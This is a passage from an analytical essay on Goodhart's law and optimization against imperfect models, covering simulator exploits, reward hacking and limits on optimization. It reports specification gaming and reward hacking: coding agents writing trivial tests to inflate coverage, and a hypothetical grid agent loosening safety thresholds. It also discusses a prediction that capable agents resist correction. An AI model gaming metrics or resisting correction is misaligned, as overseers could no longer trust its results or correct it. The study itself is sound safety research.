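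Impossibility results exist, and they don't depend on distance. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several by the computer scientist Eric Balkanski and co-authors. One concerns a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. Convex functions are bowl-shaped and have no false minima. A learner can predict the functions in this class with small average error from a reasonable number of samples, and a known function in the class is easy to minimize. But no method limited to a reasonable number of samples can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum.

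The minimum is hard to find because it depends on a hidden grouping of the variables. Part of this grouping has almost no effect on typical points, so the samples hardly ever reveal it, and a learner can predict well without knowing it. The result holds for samples from any distribution, so a better choice of old designs wouldn't help. But it is a worst-case result, and a particular engineering problem may be much easier.

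### Accuracy along the search path

Qian and colleagues propose requiring the surrogate to be accurate at every design the optimizer evaluates while searching it. This requirement falls between average accuracy and accuracy everywhere. For gradient methods, the surrogate's slopes have to be accurate instead of its values.

They prove that this is sufficient for convex functions. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is within ζ of the true one at every step, the true gradient is never larger than G, and no two options are further apart than D. After T steps of gradient descent with a suitable step size, the average of the points visited has a true value within

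(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the minimum. More steps shrink the first term and leave the second unchanged, so longer searches don't weaken the guarantee. The straight-line surrogate for the girder fails the condition, because the error in its slope grows from 4 tonnes per decimetre at the start of the search to 36 at the end.

Another theorem covers building a set by repeatedly adding the item that appears to help most, when each item adds less the more the set already contains. For a set of ten items, this method guarantees at least 65% of the best possible total if the values are exact. The guarantee falls to 59% if the surrogate's values along the path are within 1% of the truth, and to 30% if they are within 10%.

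Neither theorem requires the surrogate to be accurate at the best design, which the search may never visit. The 2ε proof needs that accuracy because underrating the best design could cause a large regret. In these two theorems, convexity or diminishing returns limits how good the unvisited designs can be, given what the optimizer finds along its path. Robot and protein design problems generally lack such structure, so accurate values along the path would limit the disappointment but not the regret.

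The condition is also hard to check with only old data. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems only motivate their practical method, UGTL. UGTL links old designs into sequences that resemble the path of an improving search and trains a generative model on them. The model produces new sequences meant to reach a higher value than any in the data. UGTL then uses an ensemble of surrogates to pick 128 varied designs from these sequences, so it still relies on learned scores.

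They compared 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. The table shows the best true score among 128 designs for four of the methods, and each method's average rank among all 25. The scores differ slightly from those in the earlier table because they come from different runs.

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
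| Conservative surrogate | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| RaM (ranking) | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 | 4.8 |
| UGTL | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 3.1 |

RaM matched the conservative surrogate on the two robots and avoided that surrogate's loss on Superconductor. These results are better evidence for ranking than the uneven comparison of bounds, though they don't explain why the ordinary surrogate fails so badly on Ant while RaM doesn't. UGTL had the best average rank, but on TF Bind 8, where the old data cover half of all possible designs, it scored slightly lower than plain gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate.

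## Physics simulators: evolved antennas and evolved walking robots

A physics simulator uses the laws of electromagnetism or mechanics to calculate how a new design will behave, unlike a model fitted to old designs. Engineers often search such simulators with *evolutionary algorithms*, which score a population of designs, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat. One such search produced an antenna that flew in space, while others produced robots that walk well only in simulation.

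### The ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission needed antennas for three satellites, each about half a metre wide. Each antenna had to work at two frequencies, 7.2 and 8.5 gigahertz, cover a wide range of directions and fit into a cylinder 15 centimetres high and 15 centimetres across. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) describe how they evolved one in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*. In their main system, each design was a short program of commands such as "add a wire" and "turn". The program built one bent arm, and the antenna consisted of four copies of that arm.

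The model was NEC4, a program that calculates the fields around wires. It divides the wires into short segments, approximately solves Maxwell's equations for the current in each segment and adds up the radiation. The two results that mattered were *gain* and *voltage standing wave ratio* (VSWR). Gain is the strength of the signal in a given direction, compared with an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. At 0 decibels (dB) the two are equal, and at 3 dB the antenna sends about twice the power in that direction. VSWR measures how much of the signal reflects back where the cable meets the antenna, and is 1 if none does.

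The algorithm minimized the product of three numbers:

- the VSWRs at the two frequencies multiplied together, with a penalty for high values and no credit for going below 1.1
- 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall in gain below 0.5 dB, over directions 5 degrees apart
- 1 plus a tenth for every direction in which the gain was below about 0 dB

The mission required a gain of at least 0 dB in directions between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis. Lohn and colleagues set the target 0.5 dB higher to leave room for errors in the simulation. If the simulated gain had a uniform error bound of 0.5 dB, or about 12% of the power, every antenna that met the target would also meet the requirement. The margin is ε instead of 2ε because the chosen antenna had to meet a fixed standard rather than be the best possible, so only an overestimate of its gain could cause a failure.

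They also scored each antenna several times, with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. This penalized designs that would need perfect manufacturing.

The best antenna met the gain requirement in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. Its measured VSWR was slightly too high, which Lohn and colleagues attribute to a mismatch in the test equipment. NASA then changed the satellites' orbit and added a requirement for gain near the axis, where a four-armed antenna of this kind radiates nothing. The team switched to a single arm and had a new design within a month. In 2006, Linden, Hornby and colleagues reported that the new antenna had also passed in the chamber. The antenna launched on 22 March 2006 and became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

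A pass shows that the solver's error at the chosen design was small enough, but not how small it was. The same team also evolved an antenna for a communications satellite, and its laboratory results agreed well with the simulation. On a mock-up of the ST5 satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached an efficiency of 93%, compared with 38% for a pair that a contractor designed by hand. But the contractor had aimed for a somewhat different gain pattern.

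### Why the antenna solver was hard to exploit

Physicists have known the equations for these fields since the nineteenth century, and at a single frequency they are linear. NEC4 therefore solves one set of linear equations per frequency, so errors can't build up over time steps. Much of its error comes from dividing the wires into segments. Shorter segments generally reduce this error, as long as they remain long compared with the wire's thickness. An engineer can check a suspicious design by halving the segment length and seeing whether the computed gain changes.

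The limits on allowed shapes also helped. The algorithm could only bend thin wires inside a small space, and the later version allowed no branches because the team had found branched antennas hard to build precisely. These limits still allow some shapes that such a solver handles badly, like wires that nearly touch.

The scoring also did little to favor designs whose performance the solver overestimated. An antenna that met every target scored 1.21, the lowest and best possible score. If the solver had mistakenly given some odd shape an enormous gain, that shape would have scored no better than a sound design that met the targets.

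Lohn and colleagues accepted one error deliberately. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths wide, which made it slow to simulate, so their algorithm scored antennas as if they stood on an infinite metal plate. They then simulated the resulting designs on a plate the size and shape of the satellite's top. Using a fast model for the search and a better one for the finalists is sensible, but if the fast model underrates a good antenna and the search drops it, the better model never tests it.

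A model of well-understood physics can still have a large error on some inputs. The checkerboards in the heat-plate problem came from a solver for a familiar equation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case, in which the computer scientist William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point, where the model gave a very low energy. After the physicists ruled this out, the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law.

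### Free energy in simulated bodies

Robot simulators have to follow a body through time, which they do in small steps. The simplest way is Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step, so that

new position = old position + speed × Δt

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator first used Euler's method, which worked well for typical motion. But some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the method's errors accumulated into free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

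A limb on a frictionless spring shows how this can happen. Its true energy never changes, but each Euler step of length Δt multiplies the simulated energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. The table shows the factor by which the simulated energy grows in one second.

| Swings per second | Step of 1 millisecond | Step of 0.1 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.004 |
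| 5 | 2.7 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 6.4 million | 4.9 |

A slow limb gains too little energy to notice. A shorter time step reduces the error at every speed, but faster twitching increases it again. Shortening the time step therefore gives a useful uniform error bound only if something also limits how fast the creatures can move.

Collisions cause a related problem. Between two time steps, a foot can move below the ground before the simulator detects the contact. Many simulators then push it out with a spring-like force, which releases energy in proportion to the square of the depth. A foot landing at 1 metre per second sinks up to 1 millimetre with a time step of 1 millisecond and up to 1 centimetre with a time step of 10 milliseconds, so the longer time step can release 100 times as much energy.

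Nick Cheney and co-workers had this problem while evolving soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots of only a few cells, which sank into the ground, bounced out and drifted along by vibrating. The researchers fixed this by raising the minimum size, adjusting the time step and adding damping at the ground.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, describes newer examples. In one, two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator by trial and error. Hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.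 A shorter time step would not have prevented the surfing, because a rule the designers had written allowed it.

### Friction, balance and the reality gap

A foot grips the floor only while its sideways push stays below a certain fraction of the force pressing it down. Suppose the simulator sets this fraction at 0.60, but the true value is 0.55. The mistake does no harm to a gait that never pushes above 0.40, which grips in both, but a gait that pushes at 0.59 grips in the simulator and slips on the real floor. If pushing harder makes the robot faster, the search will favour gaits close to the limit, where the simulator's prediction error is large.

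Unstable motion also magnifies small errors. When a one-metre pole is balanced on end, a small error in its angle grows tenfold about every 0.6 seconds. A robot that is always close to falling is therefore much harder to predict than one that stays stable.

Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real performance the *reality gap*. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) measured it for a four-legged robot with eight motors, scored by how far it walked in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gait covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in the simulator but only 411 on the real robot, a gap of 883 millimetres.

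They could also estimate regret, which is rarely possible, because two numbers determined the gait. They tested 5,500 gaits on the real robot and 5,500 in the simulator and interpolated the rest. The best real gait covered about 1,500 millimetres (mm), so the average regret was about 1,090 mm. A uniform error bound for this simulator would have to be at least 883 mm, so 2ε would be at least 1,766 mm, which is more than the best gait covers.

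The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real map had only one important peak, which partly matched one of the four. Still, many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and in reality. The simulator was accurate for a useful subset of gaits, but the search had no information to identify them.

### Hiding details with noise

In the 1990s, the roboticist Nick Jakobi proposed hiding the unreliable parts of a simulator in an "envelope of noise". He hypothesized that if a controller evolved to work reliably despite the noise, it would also work in reality, regardless of the simulator's accuracy. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) quotes this hypothesis and calls it radical.

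When noise is added to a simulator, the optimizer scores each way of moving by its average over many versions of the simulator instead of its result in one. Suppose a trick carries a robot 50 metres in one faulty version out of 100 and 0 metres in the rest, while an ordinary walk covers 5 metres in all of them. The trick beats the walk in the faulty version, but it averages only 0.5 metres over all 100 and loses. Raising the temperature in VizDoom made tricks unreliable in much the same way.

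Averaging over versions of a simulator doesn't remove an error they all share. If every version used Euler's method with the same time step, twitching would create energy from nothing in all of them. Someone therefore has to guess which details are wrong so that they can be varied. Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to randomize or how, and that the choice is especially hard for legged robots.

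The modern form of the idea, *domain randomization*, varies the simulator's physical parameters, such as masses, friction and delays. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) tested it on two real machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball in the centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks there, but on the real machines they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Policies trained with randomization usually succeeded on both.

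*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves a guarantee for an ideal version of this method. The loss per step, compared with the best policy for the real environment, shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer. The theorem assumes that the simulators are either finite in number or vary smoothly, and that the real environment is one of them, so it doesn't cover a fault that every simulator shares.

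### Learning where the simulator is right

Mouret and colleagues use a few real tests to predict how well the simulator will match reality for each gait. They call this prediction the *transferability* of the gait. Their method works as follows:

1. Evolve a population of gaits in the simulator, favouring both long simulated distances and high predicted transferability.
2. Every 20 generations, test one gait on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest of the population.
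3. Compare the robot's real path with its simulated path, and update the predictions for similar gaits.
4. After 200 generations, choose the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted transferability is high enough.

This took about ten real tests. The predictions used three features of the simulated walk: the distance, the average height of the robot's body and its final heading.

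With so few tests, the simulator's error may be easier to predict than the distance. A model of the distance would in effect have to learn mechanics, while a simple rule, such as expecting larger errors for gaits with very fast movements, can predict much of the error.

The chosen gaits covered nearly the same distance on the robot as in the simulator, and they did better on the robot than gaits from any other method compared. Fitting a model to real distances didn't significantly improve on evolving gaits directly on the robot with 20 tests. Starting from the best simulated gait and adjusting it on the robot helped, but the resulting gaits were still much worse than those from the transferability method.

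None of the chosen gaits came close to the best real distance of about 1,500 millimetres. One possible reason is that transferability penalizes underestimates as well as overestimates, so the search also avoids gaits that would do better in reality than in the simulator. Predictions of transferability can also be wrong, and the search will favour gaits for which they are too high. Testing unusual gaits during the search helps to catch these errors, but about ten tests can't rule them out.

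Tests on the real robot can also help tune the simulator's noise. The method in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) trains a policy in randomized simulators, measures its score on the real robot and uses that score to choose a better range of simulators for the next round.

### Simulation optimization bias

Even if the randomization is right, a program can train on only a limited number of simulators. The policy that does best on them usually looks better than it is, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Muratore and colleagues call this effect *simulation optimization bias* and define it as the expected score of the best policy on n random simulators, minus the highest average score any policy can get over all possible simulators.

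The bias is never negative. The policy with the highest overall average is a candidate for every random set of simulators, so the best policy on each set scores at least as well as that one does on the same set.

Suppose a slow gait covers 6 metres on every floor, while a fast gait covers 10 metres on rough floors and none on slippery ones. If half of all floors are slippery, the slow gait is better, because it averages 6 metres and the fast gait 5. But a program that trains on one rough floor will choose the fast gait. The table shows the expected results in metres, where regret and disappointment are calculated from the average over all floors.

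| Floors used in training | Bias | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The expected disappointment always equals the bias plus the expected regret. Training on more floors reduces all three, but only for this mixture of floors. If every real floor is slippery, the fast gait covers no distance, however many simulated floors the program used.

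Muratore and colleagues use an estimate of the remaining loss to decide when to stop training. Their program trains a candidate policy on one set of random simulators. It then draws several new sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate. If the reference policies do much better than the candidate on the sets they were trained on, the candidate was fitted too closely to its own set, and the program starts again with more simulators. It stops when a statistical upper limit on the average difference in performance falls below a chosen threshold.

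The comparison favours the references because each one is tested on the simulators it was trained on, so the estimate tends to be cautious. But training may not find the best reference policy, which can make the candidate look better than it is. The guarantee is approximate and covers only environments from the same distribution as the simulators. The tests on the real machines provide little evidence for the stopping rule, since another randomized method without it usually succeeded too.

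### What real tests add

None of these three remedies establishes a uniform error bound for the real world, but a physical test directly measures the error for the design tested, whatever the cause.

For a short list of gaits, enough tests also give a uniform bound, through Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. Suppose there are ten gaits, and each run records whether the robot reaches a finish line within ten seconds. An ε of about 0.055 then takes 1,000 runs per gait, or about 28 hours of walking in total. The bound doesn't cover gaits that the simulator kept off the list.

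Real-world tests can also miss problems they don't measure. Dharna and colleagues describe a learned controller that kept the plasma stable in a real fusion reactor. It used magnetic coils meant for another purpose and strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team not to use that controller again. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it.

In another experiment in the collection, Bird and Layzell used real hardware instead of a simulator to evolve an electronic circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio, amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory. Each test lasted only 2 milliseconds, too short to show that the signal was unsteady.

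## What the cases share, and how they fit the kinds of Goodhart's law

In all these cases, the regret comes from the model overrating the chosen option by more than it overrated the best one. Goodhart's law comes in several kinds because such an error can arise in several ways. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, named four kinds in an online post, and Manheim and Garrabrant later gave each one a simple mathematical model.

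### The four kinds as statements about error

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus a normally distributed error, so an option with a high metric probably has both a good true value and a lucky error. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, equate this with the optimizer's curse. Their example is a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest ones will be worse than a coach would expect from extending the general trend to them.

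Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided", and an inexact metric does diverge from the goal among the top options. Some of the lost value may still be recoverable. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. With ten options, the one with the highest estimate has an average true value of 1.12. A Bayesian can tell that an estimate near 10 is almost certainly too high and one near −10 too low. Correcting for this recovers the true values almost exactly, and choosing the best option then raises the average to 1.54, the highest possible with ten such options.

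*Extremal* Goodhart comes from error that grows outside the reference distribution. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms. In *model insufficiency*, a simple formula fits ordinary options, but selection moves to options where the neglected terms matter. The footbridge firm's straight-line model of girder depth fails in this way. In a *change of regime*, the relationship changes beyond some point. For example, the goal might equal the metric plus x up to a threshold, and the metric plus y beyond it. The error then jumps from −x to −y, and y can't be learned from data below the threshold. A wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure is one such case.

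*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a correlation breaks because someone intervenes. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one doesn't bring rain. Someone can also intervene on the metric itself, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a hypothetical program that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

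Causal failure doesn't require any misunderstanding of the original relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that windmills slow the wind, so building many of them can invalidate the measurements that justified them. To take an exaggerated case, suppose a wind map is exact and a single turbine would produce 10 units of power, but each additional turbine lowers the output of every turbine by 0.1 units. The map predicts 10n units for n turbines, while they actually produce

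10n × [1 − 0.01(n − 1)]

A developer with room for 100 turbines who trusts the map will build all 100, expect 1,000 units and get 10. Fifty turbines would have produced 255. *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls the corresponding effect in machine learning *performativity*. For example, a recommendation system changes the tastes it predicts.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent decides where the errors go. Manheim and Garrabrant write the regulator's metric as its goal plus an error X, and let the agent favour options on which the product of X and the agent's own goal is high. Suppose a supplier wants to sell expensive cables and knows where the firm's simulator is wrong. The product is high for designs with expensive cables and overrated strength, and also for designs with cheap cables and underrated strength. The firm's selection then discards the underrated designs, so most of the designs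 left at the top have expensive cables, even though the supplier never changed the simulator.

An incentive can also create the opponent. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Demski and Garrabrant add that an optimizer may not need an outside opponent, because a large enough space of options will include some that carry out adversarial strategies themselves.

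Later writers don't always use the labels the same way. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies them to coding agents, calls a failure regressional if the correlation between proxy and objective weakens under optimization, and extremal if further optimization does active harm. Its example of extremal failure is an agent that is told to maximize test coverage and writes trivial tests that run every line of code without checking the logic. These definitions classify failures by the result of optimization instead of the source of the error. Heavy-tailed noise can do harm without any change of regime, and these definitions would call that failure extremal even though its source is regressional.

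### What a uniform bound covers

A uniform bound caps regressional loss at 2ε but does not remove it. The cap may be very loose: in the example with errors of ±10, it is 20, while choosing the highest estimate loses only 0.42 on average. Normally distributed noise has no largest possible value, so in Manheim and Garrabrant's model a uniform bound exists only for a fixed list of options and estimates, and it tends to grow as the list gets longer.

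The bound is more useful against extremal failure, because it rules out a large loss in any region it covers. The straight-line model of the girder is within 2 tonnes of the truth at all five tested depths, but 322 tonnes too high at a depth of 20 decimetres. An error bound of 2 tonnes at every depth the search could reach would rule out the 322-tonne error, but a bound that covered only the tested depths would not.

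In the causal case, the error bound has to hold after the intervention. The wind map has zero error at every site before construction. If the options are complete building plans and their value is the power they actually produce, the map's largest error is 990 units. Both figures are correct, but the ε in the 2ε theorem has to be the second one.

The theorem does not depend on where errors come from. Even if an enemy chose every error, the optimizer would lose at most 2ε, provided that the bound still held after the enemy's response. This condition can easily fail. When an attacker adapted to the scores of a sealed test panel, the scores overstated the attacker's progress by 3.24 on average, about twice the limit for updates fixed in advance.

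Regret also compares the chosen option only with the others on the list. If the authorities choose between two bounties that both lead people to breed cobras, the better bounty has zero regret even though it leaves more cobras than before. The list therefore has to include the option of offering no bounty.

A commenter on *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, who appears to be Manheim, objects that the result assumes a correct model of the system and no adversarial pressure, and so covers only regressional Goodhart. This is a fair objection to Langlois's version, which assumes the transition probabilities are known. The underlying argument is more general, but applying it to the other kinds of Goodhart requires establishing ε under much harder conditions.

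### Why average accuracy protects against none of them

Suppose an option has probability p under the reference distribution. A mean absolute error of MAE then allows an error on that option as large as

MAE/p

If the mean error is 0.01, the error on an option that turns up once in a billion draws could be as large as 10 million. If the option has zero probability, the average error doesn't limit the error on it. An optimizer that searches every option will find such an error if it is large and positive.

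Each kind of Goodhart's law can produce an option where the model's error is large but barely affects the average error. In the regressional kind, noise occasionally makes an option look much better than it is. In the extremal kind, the option lies where the reference distribution has little or no weight. In the causal kind, data collected before an intervention don't describe the world after it. In the adversarial kind, an adversary can deliberately look for options too rare to affect the test score.

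Unlimited search can still work well with a model that is accurate only on average, but this depends on assumptions about the noise, such as that it is normal and independent of the true value. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's faults, so guarantees based on it may be too cautious for a particular model.

### Which kinds give warning

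Demski and Garrabrant think the four kinds tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. Someone who has corrected for noise may therefore conclude too early that the problem is solved.

Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. An engineer can measure noise in ordinary data, but a weak search may never enter the region where an extremal error begins. In principle, Bayesian estimates handle both kinds, but they require a prior that gives the true situation a reasonable probability. Such a prior is harder to trust in the extremal case, because the search selects proposals that score well under that same prior. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that human judgement would remain reliable under such a search either. Adversarial failure is even harder to detect in advance, since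 an adversary has a reason to behave well until testing is over.

They also say that extremal failure involves a sharp change in behaviour. This fits a change of regime better than model insufficiency. The error in the girder model, for example, grows smoothly with depth.

Gao and colleagues used the taxonomy to interpret their curve for the true score under best-of-N sampling, d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, and they took the difference between its slope and α to be regressional loss. They attributed the β term, which eventually makes the true score fall, mostly to extremal failure.

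Causal failure would look like regressional failure in their data. If informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may reward length as a sign of information, and selection then produces long answers that lack the information. They expected no adversarial failure because they considered their 2022 models too weak for it, but warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

The curve alone can't confirm this interpretation, because, as Gao and colleagues note, noise that isn't normally distributed could also make the true score fall. The distinction does have a practical consequence. They calculated what would happen in reinforcement learning if developers collected fresh human feedback and retrained the reward model over k rounds. If α and β stay constant and the distances covered in each round add up, the final true score rises by

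βd·ln k

Four rounds would add about 1.4βd compared with one. Retraining would therefore reduce the loss associated with β but leave the regressional loss in α.

### The seven cases compared

The table gives one example from each case, except that the antenna and the walking robot have separate rows.

| Case | What was known about the error | Over which options | How hard the search pressed | What was lost | What reduced the loss |
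|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function with bounded error | At most ε | Every state and action | Full search over policies | At most 2ε per step | Correcting known bias, more measurements |
| Model accurate on average | Mean of 0.0000011 | A million bridge designs, equally weighted | Full search | Regret of 1, the most possible | Random choice from the top 1%: regret of 0.005 |
| Noisy estimates | Normal, standard deviation of 10 tonnes | 1,000 bridge designs | Full search | 23 tonnes of disappointment, 9 of regret | Shrinkage: no disappointment, same regret |
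| Best-of-N with the smallest reward model | An average only | Ordinary answers from Mistral-7B | 8,192 answers per question | Accuracy 12.1% below a single answer's | Pessimism: 4.2% above |
| Agent in a learned game | An average only | Images from random play | Evolution of 1,088 weights | 193 steps survived, 2,086 predicted | More randomness in the model: 1,092 steps |
| Robot shapes from old data (Ant) | An average only | Old shapes, without the best ones | 200 gradient steps from 128 shapes | Best score down from 0.565 to 0.293 | Conservative training: 0.944 |
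| Evolved antenna | Main sources, but no proven bound | Thin bent wires in a small space | Evolution, with no credit beyond the targets | No shortfall in gain | Safety margin, limits on shape |
| Evolved walking robot | No bound in advance | Gaits | Evolution | 411 mm walked, 1,294 predicted | About ten real tests: close to the prediction |

The amount of search doesn't explain the losses. With 10,000 measurements of each reward, an optimizer can choose among 10⁶⁰ policies and lose at most 0.044 per step. But a language model did worse when it searched over 8,192 answers (only about 8 nats of KL divergence) than when it didn't search. The entries for search also have no common unit, and even KL divergences are hard to compare across methods.

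The losses also differ in kind. Shrinkage completely corrects the firm's forecast, but the firm still ends up with the same bridge. On Ant, the search returned designs worse than the ones it started from.

Several remedies needed some access to the true objective: scores in the real game to choose the temperature, test results to set the degree of pessimism, and real walks for the robot. The antenna team could set its margin beforehand because it had a fixed target and some idea of how wrong the solver might be.

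Only the noisy estimates fit one of Garrabrant's kinds exactly. The learned game, Ant and the walking robot are mainly extremal, and best-of-N probably mixes kinds. The one bad design in a million is harder to place, because it lies inside the reference distribution and the error on it isn't random noise. No case in the table involves an opponent with goals of its own, since even the controllers that stopped monsters from firing evolved under selection for score alone. The table is therefore weak evidence about adversarial or causal failure.

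### The case for a limit on optimization

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers should limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI systems, because errors are unavoidable and nobody can find the breaking point in advance. It starts from what it calls the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*, the belief that training produces a system that fully satisfies its training objective. The shortfall has three parts:

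- approximation error, because no finite model can represent every possible function
- estimation error, because the training data are only a sample of the real world
- optimization error, because training stops before it finds the best available model

None of these can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, which doesn't happen in practice. A second gap lies between the training objective and what the developers want. People's preferences are vague, context-dependent and often inconsistent, so no formula captures them fully.

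According to the results on tails, whether strong optimization helps, stops helping or does harm depends largely on how the tail of the error compares with the tail of the true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers can't know these tails because they can't write down the true objective. It also argues that harm is the plausible default, since the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out.

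A model that is wrong by 0.01 on every option violates the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, but an optimizer that trusts it loses at most 0.02, so the existence of errors doesn't establish the danger. The argument must also address whether anyone can show that the errors stay small on the options the system can reach. It is stronger here, because the three-part shortfall is an average over situations, and making it small would not provide a uniform bound.

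An unknown tail is also no reason to assume harm. In the experiments in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, so optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to a fall in the true reward. The figure is a poor estimate for general-purpose AI, because the problems were small and artificial and the result depends on which proxies the researchers chose.

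A developer also doesn't have to locate the breaking point to stop before it. The stopping rule in the same paper needs only an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It finds the point on the training path with the best guaranteed result over all true rewards within that angle. Just beyond this point, only one of those possible rewards would start to fall, while most of the others would continue to rise. This makes the rule safe, but it is also why the rule gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average.

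*Take Goodhart Seriously* would reply that nobody can establish such an angle for an objective nobody can write down. But people can often judge an outcome they couldn't have specified. Gao and colleagues could predict how the true score would change under much harder optimization because their gold model could score any answer. The prospects are much worse where people can't judge the results, or where the first serious failure would be permanent.

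A central part of the paper's concern is that the loss could be permanent. The paper predicts that capable agents will protect themselves and resist correction, because doing so helps with almost any goal. If that is right, developers can't optimize until performance falls and then go back, as experimenters can with a simulated robot. This prediction is more disputed than the claim that errors exist, and the paper cites critics who doubt that such behaviour is inevitable.

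*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a formal argument for a lower bound on how many bits of information a proxy must carry about the true reward if a very capable agent is to maximize the proxy safely. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, divided by the chance that a given outcome is attainable. If identifying a safe outcome takes a terabyte and each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the proxy would need on the order of a billion terabytes. The requirement is this large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable and has to provide for alternatives.

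The basic theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But a uniform bound on untested options requires a known connection between them and the tested ones. An extension of the theorem allows perfect generalization within known groups of outcomes but none between groups. The requirement can remain just as large if the outcomes in each group are all attainable or all unattainable together. Richer connections between outcomes might reduce it, but the paper leaves them to later work.

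*Take Goodhart Seriously* suggests limiting optimization by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or by restricting a model's capacity. But nobody can tell whether a margin is wide enough without knowing where further optimization starts to lower the true value. A quantilizer avoids part of this difficulty because its error bound follows from the reference distribution and the average error, so it doesn't require an estimate of that point.

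Demski and Garrabrant still consider quantilizers risky, because stricter selection will appear to improve performance until the quantilizer fails, which may happen suddenly. They add that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds another agent.
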